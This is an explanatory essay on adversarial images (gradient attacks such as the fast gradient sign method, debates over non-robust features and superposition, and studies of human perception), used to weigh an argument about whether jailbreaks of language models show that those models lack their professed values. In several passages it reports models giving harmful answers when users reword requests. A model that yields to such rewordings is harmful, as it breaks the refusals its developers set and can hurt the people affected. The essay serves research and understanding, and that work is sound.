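# Adversarial images and whether caring requires worst-case robustness

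## What are adversarial images, and why do they bear on caring?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make an image-recognition program mislabel it. The change is usually one that people barely notice. In the best-known case, researchers shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the program labelled the result "gibbon". Security researchers study such images because an attacker could use them, for instance to get past face recognition.

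The same images also figure in an argument about the values of AI systems. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that draw out harmful answers. Some writers conclude that the models do not care about the values they profess. Caring about a value here means being moved to act by it, not only knowing what it is. The opposing argument is that a model that misbehaves under a contrived prompt may still have the value, just as a program that mislabels a doctored photograph of a cat may still have the concept of a cat.

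### How a classifier learns, and how the same calculation defeats it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), so one that is 224 pixels high and 224 wide has 150,528. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network outputs a percentage for each label, which researchers call its confidence.

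Training sets the network's parameters. Engineers feed the network photographs that people have already labelled and compute a loss for each one, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label little confidence. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. They move each parameter a small step the opposite way, which lowers the loss a little. After many such steps, the network also labels most new photographs correctly.

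The same calculation can vary the picture instead of the parameters. As Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, put it in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) write training and attack in the same form in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. With θ for the parameters, x for the picture and y for its correct label, training holds the pictures fixed and looks for the θ that makes loss(θ, x, y) small. An attack holds θ fixed and looks for a small change δ to the picture that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) large. The gradient now gives, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error.

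### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. Almost anyone would expect a network that handles new photographs well to handle slightly altered ones too, since a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, measured by its Euclidean length, that would make the network give that label. An exact search is too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine.

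The method worked on every network and every sample the researchers tried. For AlexNet, the network whose success in a 2012 competition set off the boom in deep learning, they altered photographs so that it labeled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

Random noise fooled networks far less than changes found by searching. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left about half of the labels correct, while searched-for changes about a sixteenth as large left none correct. Adversarial images made against one network also fooled another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split their training images of digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They made adversarial images against one network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and gave the resulting images to the other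 network, which got 43% of them wrong. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

A year later came a much cheaper method and an explanation to go with it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search by a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the picture. The attacker calculates this gradient once and uses only its sign, raising each of the picture's numbers by ε where the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where the gradient is negative.

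The panda example comes from this work and used the network GoogLeNet, with an ε of 0.007. According to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture, the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. Confident errors like this were common. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, a stronger type of network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

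### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and his co-authors traced the weakness to the arithmetic of long sums. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the picture's 150,528 numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat scores 3.

An attacker may now change each number by 1/255, one step in an ordinary image file. If the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative weight, each product falls by 0.01/255. Each decrease is negligible, but all 150,528 of them add up to about 5.9, so the score drops from 3 to about −2.9 and the label changes.

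If a coin flip decides each sign instead, about half the products rise and half fall, and they nearly cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) movement of a sum of n such terms grows with √n rather than n. Here it is about 0.015, so the score stays close to 3. In general, with n inputs, weights of size m and steps of size ε, the chosen signs move the score by εmn and random signs move it by about εm√n. The chosen signs therefore move it about √n times as far, which is about 388 times for the 150,528 inputs here. For random signs to move this score by 3, each number would have to change by more than three quarters of the range from black to white.

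Real networks are not linear, so the figure of 388 does not automatically apply to them. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, for a linear classifier, random noise must with high probability be on the order of √n times as large as the worst-case change to flip the label. They showed that the same holds for a non-linear classifier if the boundary between two labels is flat enough near the picture. They also tested attacks limited to the worst change within a randomly picked subset of directions. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the size of the change needed to flip the label was on average within about 4% of the prediction, even when the attacker had only a hundredth of the directions. This is decent evidence that the boundaries in real networks are flat enough. With that few directions, the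 attacker needs a change only ten times as large as the unrestricted worst case, so an attack can succeed without using the exact worst-case change.

When Goodfellow and colleagues followed a single image along the attack direction, they found that the wrong labels filled long, unbroken stretches. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial images sit in countless tiny pockets, scattered among normal images as the rational numbers are among the reals. On Goodfellow and colleagues' account, the direction of the change matters, not the exact point it reaches. Random changes still seldom follow an adversarial direction, because in a space of 150,528 dimensions a random step has almost no component along any given direction.

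### Average case and worst case

Two formulas separate what the classifier does well from what it does badly. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x, and draw pictures with their correct labels y at random from some stated source. Average-case accuracy is the share of right answers:

A = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

Worst-case robustness requires the right response on every input in a stated set. If the set contains everything within distance ε of an ordinary picture, its measure is the share of pictures for which no allowed change produces an error:

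R(ε) = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

When ε is zero, R equals A, and as ε grows, R can only stay level or fall. R can fall nearly to zero even when A is high. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of them, so A was 0.984. With ε = 0.25, the one-step method raised the error rate to 99%. For a linear classifier with two labels, this method finds the true worst case, so R(0.25) was about 0.01.

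Standard training aims at low average loss, and an image that almost never turns up adds almost nothing to that average. Mądry and colleagues therefore think that adversarial images should not surprise anyone, since the engineers never trained the models for R. Adversarial training does aim for R, by training the model on images perturbed to make it fail.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that an attack may make, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Researchers mostly use two measures. One is the largest change to any single number, written ‖δ‖∞. The other is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 1/255 gives a largest change of 0.004 and a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Zack Davis, in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), puts the typical Euclidean distance between two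 ImageNet photographs at about 130. A Euclidean budget of 1.5 also lets an attacker change only two numbers, each from 0 to 1, which a limit of 0.004 on each number forbids.

Either budget is a stand-in for what people mean, which is a change that leaves the picture showing the same thing. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any photograph into any other, and then the new label is correct. Davis points out that this is why no program can certify an image as adversarial. A program can find inputs with high loss, but a person has to look at one and judge that it still shows a panda.

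### Three things "robust" can mean

Hardly anyone demands that a classifier be right on all possible inputs, and it is unclear what that would require, because nearly every possible combination of pixel values looks like television static. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on digits, and counted it as an error whenever the network gave any digit more than 50% confidence. The error rate was 98.35%. They concluded that such networks behave sensibly only on the very small fraction of possible inputs that resembles their training data.

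The formula for R(ε) expresses a narrower demand, to be right on all inputs near ordinary ones, and most research on adversarial images uses this standard. It always depends on how much change is allowed and how that change is measured, and a classifier that meets it for one kind of change may fail it for another. Mądry notes in the slides for a talk, *Machine Learning*, that rotating a picture and shifting it sideways is enough to make leading vision models fail, although even a small rotation can change many pixel values by a lot.

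Users mostly need a classifier that is right on the inputs it is likely to receive. This is average-case accuracy again, but measured on the pictures that come in after release, which rarely match the training pictures exactly. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can cause errors even when nobody intends harm. For example, a camera gets dirty, or snow falls in a city where all the training photographs were taken in summer. If there are attackers, however, the likely inputs include adversarial images, and robustness near ordinary inputs becomes a practical requirement.

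Carlini argues that if an adversary cannot cause a failure on purpose, randomness will not cause one either, so an attack is a good way to estimate the true worst case. But a system that withstands random changes may still fail against an attacker. In the linear example, the attacker flips the label by changing each number by one step, while random changes of the same size will practically never flip it.

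### The argument from image classifiers

The argument responds to a claim in an online essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. ("Jailbreaking" means wording a prompt so that a model does what its developers trained it to refuse.) The essay argues that the rule against helping people do serious harm is simple and appears throughout the training text, and that developers reinforce it heavily and have every commercial reason to make it hold. Yet models still break it when someone words the request in an unusual way. The essay concludes that models have not internalised the rule and have learned only narrow substitutes that produce the right refusals on familiar requests. A footnote considers the reply that this is merely a failure of adversarial robustness, and rejects it because the models seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

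The argument from image classifiers is a developed form of the reply in that footnote. In steps:

1. A well-trained image classifier labels ordinary photographs correctly almost every time.
2. For almost any such photograph, an attacker can find a change within a small budget that makes the same classifier give a wrong label.
3. The classifier nevertheless has the concepts that its labels name, such as the concept of a cat.
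4. So worst-case failure is compatible with having a concept.
5. Caring about a value is like having a concept in this respect: if worst-case failure is compatible with the one, it is compatible with the other.
6. When a contrived prompt draws bad behaviour from a language model that otherwise behaves well, that is a worst-case failure of the same kind.
7. So the bad behaviour does not by itself show that the model does not care about the value.

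The conclusion is a modest one. It leaves open that the model does not care, and denies only that the manipulation proves it.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical, and experiments like those above settle them. Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3, and step 7 follows from steps 4 to 6.

Step 3 is mainly philosophical, because it depends on what it takes to have a concept. Goodfellow and colleagues took the results to suggest that even very accurate classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and they compared what the networks had built to a Potemkin village. The step also depends on facts about what the classifier responds to in a picture, particularly whether it relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.

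Step 5 is philosophical too. It rests on an analogy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also drawn, using cats as the example. No experiment on pictures can establish this step, because a classifier only sorts its inputs and does not pursue anything. Davis remarks that having a concept of the right thing is necessary for doing the right thing but may not be sufficient.

Step 6 covers at least two different cases. One commenter on the jailbreaking essay objected that a good agent can still be fooled, and gave the example of the boy in the novel *Ender's Game* who destroys a planet while believing he is playing a simulation. Another answered that we would call a person unethical if mere talk persuaded them to commit a murder they fully knew was wrong. Whether a manipulated model is more like the boy or the murderer is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between prompts.

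## Are the features that fool a classifier real features?

When a faint change to a photograph makes a classifier answer "gibbon", the change may be exploiting a quirk of the network that has nothing to do with gibbons, or it may be adding a faint pattern that photographs of gibbons tend to contain and people overlook. Researchers at first mostly assumed it was a quirk and expected better models to remove it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns are real. Later work has narrowed their claim, but researchers in the debate still often use their definitions and repeat their experiments.

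### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or something people have no word for. To keep the formulas short, they consider only two classes, such as cat and dog, and write the correct label y as +1 or −1. They also shift and rescale each feature so that it averages 0 over all pictures and has a variance of 1.

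A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the correct label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E stands for the average over pictures from the stated source. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The minimum is taken over every change δ within the perturbation budget. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

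Suppose a program takes two independent measurements of each picture. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and individual pictures vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second detects a faint texture and averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Used alone, the first measurement gives the right label for 84% of pictures and the second for 98%. After rescaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. If an attacker can shift either measurement by 0.04 toward the wrong label, the usefulness of the first falls only to 0.68, so it is a robust feature. The usefulness of the second falls to −0.89, and it now gives the wrong label for 98% of pictures.

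Training for accuracy does not favor the first measurement. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, each feature lowers the loss in proportion to its usefulness, regardless of its robustness. The most accurate way to combine the two measurements is to add the first to 200 times the second and answer "cat" if the total is positive. This rule labels 98.7% of pictures correctly, but an attacker can cut that to 9% by shifting only the second measurement by 0.04.

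Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this example, with any number of measurements. They proved that the damage an attacker can do depends on the mismatch between the distance measure that limits the attacker's changes and the one set by the natural spread of the data. For a fixed total spread, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training makes the classifier treat the faint measurement as noisier than it is, and so rely on it less. They therefore see adversarial images as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes count as small and the labelled pictures contain no information about that decision.

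### A data set with only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, which the definitions alone do not establish. They tried to remove such features from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They could not edit the features directly, so they used a robust classifier as a filter.

They treated the numbers that the robust classifier computes just before its final answer as its features. For each training picture, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust classifier's features for it matched those of the original. They gave the result the original's label. Because the second picture was chosen at random, anything left over from it could not predict that label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control,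 they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original test set, first without an attack and then under attack with two Euclidean budgets.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
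| Ordinary training, images filtered through a robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through a standard classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a partly robust network, so the data must contribute to the weakness. This also rules out the idea that some part of the usual training method makes networks fragile on any data.

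The filtered pictures give some robustness, but the amount is less certain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the data set and used a stronger suite of attacks. With the Euclidean budget of 0.5, they measured 18.9% accuracy under attack, close to the original figure. When they let every pixel value change by up to 4/255, accuracy fell to about 12%. Networks trained on filtered pictures by methods that do not use labels had hardly any robustness. Filtering the data therefore gives much less robustness than adversarial training.

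### Wrong labels, right answers

The second experiment drew more attention. Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary classifier and its training pictures, and chose a target class for each picture. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they used the next class on the list, so the target was "cat" for every bird and "deer" for every cat. They altered each picture slightly until the classifier gave it the target label, then stored it with that label. To a person the pictures looked unchanged, so the new labels looked wrong.

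They trained a new network on this data set and tested it on unperturbed photographs with their correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
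| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, every training picture labelled "cat" showed a bird. A child who learned from these pictures would call birds cats, but the network trained on them still often labelled real cats correctly.

In Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, the attack has to strengthen whatever faint patterns the first classifier associates with cats to make it label a bird "cat". The new network then finds these patterns in every picture labeled "cat" and learns to use them. Because the patterns also help it recognize cats in real photographs, they must be present in those photographs and can't just be quirks of the first classifier.

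Two checks support this reading. In the first, the researchers scored the next-class network against the shifted labels that a person would learn from its training pictures, such as "cat" for a bird. The network gave those labels 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time, so it had learned more from the faint patterns than from the visible animals. In the second check, they made the perturbations with a robust classifier, which relies much less on non-robust features. The network trained on those pictures gave the true labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, much as a person would.

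The same idea explains why adversarial images made against one network often fool another, even one trained on different photographs. If the faint patterns belong to the photographs, both networks are likely to learn them, and a perturbation that reverses them will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five network designs. They trained each on the next-class data, which they had made with the network ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The designs that scored higher were also fooled more often by adversarial images made against ResNet-50 when they were trained on ordinary photographs instead.

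### The objections of 2019

Three months later, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these results, with replies. According to the journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two commenters who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rebuilt the wrong-label experiment and reproduced the effect. None of the commenters reported a failed replication.

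In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) doubted that the faint patterns were the whole explanation. With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the assigned label. But a perturbation towards "cat" may also make the picture very slightly more cat-like in ways that people would recognise, and a network could learn from that trace. Goh calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in a random-target experiment. He found no sign of the effect in the next-class version, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class and a small perturbation cannot reverse that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) write in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the next-class version partly to exclude this possibility. That version is the better evidence, although its accuracies are lower.

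Critics also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one produces a feature that meets the definition, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all ordinary pictures. Ilyas and his co-authors accepted that their definition was too coarse, but replied that their experiments show more than it captures. In the next-class data, a perturbation of Goh's mixed feature would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the visible animal, and a network that learned from it would fail on the real test images.

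Another commenter, Eric Wallace, found that networks can also learn from ordinary mistakes. He trained new networks only on pictures that an earlier network had got wrong, using its wrong answers as labels, and they still did well on correctly labelled photographs. The original researchers attributed this to the same process as in their own experiment. If a mediocre classifier calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often sit on green backgrounds, a new network can learn from that mistake that green suggests "frog", which is true often enough to help. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes their result less special, because wrong labels can pass on any regularity that the first classifier used, including ones that people easily see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) attributes the wrong-label result to patterns in the perturbations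 that people can recognise. Whether such small changes sway people's own judgement is a separate question.

### Adversarial images without useful features

The most important objection came with a new kind of attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial images that contain no useful feature of the target class. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting points. An ordinary attack changes the picture so as to lower the first network's loss for the wrong label. Nakkiran minimised a sum instead:

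loss(first network, wrong label) + average loss(ten other networks, correct label)

The second term penalises any change that misleads the other ten networks. If a pattern occurs in photographs of the target class, those ten networks have probably learned it too, so the attack has to avoid it and exploit something specific to the first network.

When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, images from ordinary attacks fooled the first network 99.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Images from the new attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of image. After training on images from the new attack, a network gave the true label to 2.5% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label to 75.9%, because it had learned from the visible content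 alone.

When this replication used ordinary attacks with the same budget, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so the visible animals had the larger influence. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the order reversed, with 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. Networks evidently use both sorts of feature, and which sort has more influence depends on the details of the attack.

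Nakkiran also built a task in which, he argues, the data contain no non-robust features on any sensible definition. The network had to tell all-black squares from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a wrong label on 10% of the pictures. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network until it reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel value flipped its classification of almost every test picture. When he stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust, because it had learned the right boundary and had not yet changed it to fit the wrong labels.

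Real data sets also contain wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several in CIFAR and in the MNIST handwritten digits, and identified such labels as one cause of vulnerability (*How benign is benign overfitting?*). But removing them did not make the networks robust, so they cannot be the only cause.

Ilyas and his co-authors agreed that adversarial images can arise from such bugs and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed only that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing every bug would not eliminate adversarial images. This claim is weaker than their paper's title suggests, but the evidence supports it well. Recent work mostly assumes that both bugs and non-robust features contribute. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Useful nonrobust features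 are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images and finds useful non-robust features there too.

Nakkiran's images neither contained useful features nor transferred between networks, which strengthened the link between the two properties. Newer tests complicate that link. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that a simple attack transfers well among robust classifiers, even ones of different design, but only weakly between standard networks or between a standard and a robust one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that perturbations made with robust classifiers transfer better than others to a wide range of networks, and suggests that they disrupt features corresponding to visual concepts that many networks share. The two papers disagree about how much such perturbations affect standard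 networks, but both tie strong transfer to the classifiers that rely least on non-robust features. Transfer therefore does not prove that an attack works through patterns invisible to people.

### Useful for what?

In the 2019 experiments, a feature was "useful" if it helped predict labels. Li and colleagues consider this too weak a test, because a network will also learn to use a meaningless mark stamped on every cat picture in its training set. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, and they tested three training methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered versions of one picture as the same. Masked-image training has it fill in hidden parts of a picture, and diffusion training has it remove noise. After each kind of training, the researchers froze the network and trained only a simple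 linear classifier on its output, to see how well that output predicted the labels.

One study compared pictures filtered through a robust classifier with pictures filtered through a standard one, and expressed each accuracy as a fraction of what the same training method reached on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while the non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the non-robust features kept about 65% under ordinary training with labels, but 14% or less under contrastive and diffusion training.

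Adversarial images also transferred poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. They transferred easily between networks of different designs if all had learned from labels. In one test, an attack on the contrastive objective reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on a contrastive network from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack aimed directly at the labels reduced it to less than 1%. When the researchers simplified the contrastive attack, it reduced accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation between learning methods is a matter of degree.

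Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each specific to one way of learning. Their results do show that these patterns are much less widely useful than visible shapes and colours, but the test is somewhat biased against the patterns. The pictures in the non-robust data set mostly look like the randomly picked pictures they were made from, so what they show usually doesn't match their labels. A method that never sees labels is likely to learn what is plainly visible and ignore a faint pattern that adds little to its own task, even if that pattern predicts labels well. Though narrow, the features still predict the labels of new photographs, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

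### Too many features in too little room

Another explanation, based on how networks store features, has gained ground since 2025. A layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if their directions overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, defines superposition as storing more features than there are dimensions.

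The overlap has a price. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), then the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

Interference is the total that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It usually does little harm, because an ordinary picture activates only a few features and the network can learn to ignore small readings. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty others. A picture that fully activates two of them adds 0.2 to j's reading. An attacker who activates all fifty at a strength of only 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as the real feature at full strength. Small contributions add up the same way in a linear classifier.

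Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they adjusted the data so that the networks used more superposition, the networks mostly became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as ordinary images did, which fits the theory. They also suggest that the perturbations in the wrong-label experiment contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves. They note that nobody could yet vary superposition directly in a real network, so how much it contributes to the vulnerability remains unknown.

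Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more exact test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each number in the input counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could always tell whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. They derived the best possible attack from the overlaps between the stored directions, and the attacks found by a standard search pointed almost the same way (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

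They also used the theory to explain why attacks transfer between networks. If networks trained from different random starting points arrange their features differently, an attack on one should fail on another. With unrelated inputs, the arrangements varied and 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers made certain inputs occur together, the networks had less freedom in arranging their features. The transfer rate rose to 33% with inputs linked in pairs, and to 98% when the links forced almost the same arrangement on every network.

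The fit is looser on real photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with a narrow final layer on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the overlaps predicted how attacks affected the classes not involved. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten, although attacks still succeeded. Interference in the final layer can therefore explain only a small part of the attacks on a network whose final layer has enough room. The experiment did not measure overlaps in earlier layers, which may also matter. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

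Superposition and non-robust features may be partly the same thing. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small artificial network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 faint ones, so it had fewer features to represent. This would connect the two theories, but the set-up nearly guarantees the result, because the attacker could change the input by several times the full size of a faint feature. The network also only had to reconstruct its input, not classify it. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that no feature is fragile in itself, and that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

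### What real features mean for the argument

Step 3 of the argument from image classifiers says that a classifier has the concept of a cat even though an attacker can fool it. Bugs like Nakkiran's fit this claim easily. His network for black and white squares had learned the right distinction before it distorted its decision boundary to fit wrong labels, so one can say that such a network sorts by the right criterion and malfunctions in places. Superposition allows a similar defence if people would recognise the stored features and the errors come only from how the network packs them.

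Useful non-robust features call for a different defence of the classifier. A classifier that responds to them is not malfunctioning, because it uses evidence that is reliable on ordinary photographs and that the attacker has forged. People can be fooled in the same way. A bank clerk who checks notes for a mark under ultraviolet light will accept a fake with the right mark, and we would not conclude that the clerk lacks the concept of money. But the clerk knows that the mark is only a sign of a genuine note, and would stop trusting it on hearing of the forgery. An ordinary classifier does not distinguish between a sign and what it indicates. It outputs "cat" when the weighted evidence is high enough, and a faint texture can count for as much as ears and whiskers. This suggests that it sorts images by a different criterion from ours, one that agrees with ours on ordinary photographs but not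 under attack.

That comes close to the jailbreaking essay's charge that language models have learned only narrow substitutes. A useful non-robust feature is such a substitute, so the work of Ilyas and colleagues gives critics of step 3 some support. The support is limited because the same networks also learn from visible shapes, and they relied more on the shapes in one of Nakkiran's tests. It also varies by image. Two adversarial images can look equally harmless and both be mislabeled as cats, one because of a pattern that real cats share and the other because of a flaw in a single network. We therefore need to know how an attack worked to judge what the error reveals about the classifier's concept.

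## Do adversarial images made for machines also sway people?

People have the concept of a cat, so if the image changes that make a classifier answer "cat" also sway people, being swayed by them can't by itself show that a classifier lacks the concept. Since 2018, several research groups have tested whether such changes sway people, using images built to fool ordinary classifiers.

Discussions of this work often treat three different findings as one: people may be able to guess what a machine said about an image, their own choices may lean towards the machine's answer slightly more often than chance would explain, or they may misperceive the object and see a dog where the photograph shows a cat. Only misperception matches what happens to a classifier that labels a panda "gibbon". People can guess the machine's answer without feeling any pull towards it, and they can lean slightly towards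 that answer while still seeing the right object.

### Images shown for a fifteenth of a second

Researchers cannot calculate the gradient of a brain, so they cannot attack people the way they attack a network. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on transfer instead. They built each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre, which kept the attack from relying on detail that people cannot see.

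The photographs came in three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is visible on a screen. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random pattern that interrupted further processing, and pressed one of two buttons. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence could show up in their answers. A short exposure also limits feedback from later to earlier stages of human vision, and the networks had no such feedback.

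A perturbation might cause errors merely by degrading the picture, so as a control the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its fit with the photograph. The upside-down version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright version succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors when the perturbation was upright. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that reprints this experiment, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

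In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". General damage to the picture cannot explain a preference between two wrong answers. People chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes.

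This condition is good evidence that the perturbations sway people's choices in a specific direction, but weaker evidence that people misperceived anything. Four of the six people who glimpsed one doctored spider pressed "snake", compared with one of the four who glimpsed the original. Those who pressed "snake" may have misperceived the spider, or they may have seen only a dark shape with thin parts and had to press something. We can't tell which from a button press. Elsayed and colleagues report that with unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object.

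Veerabadran and colleagues also describe a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, in which 50 people recruited online made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that some of the original effect may come from perturbations that hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. The controls do not rule this out, because their perturbations are upside down and hide different parts.

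### Guessing what the machine said

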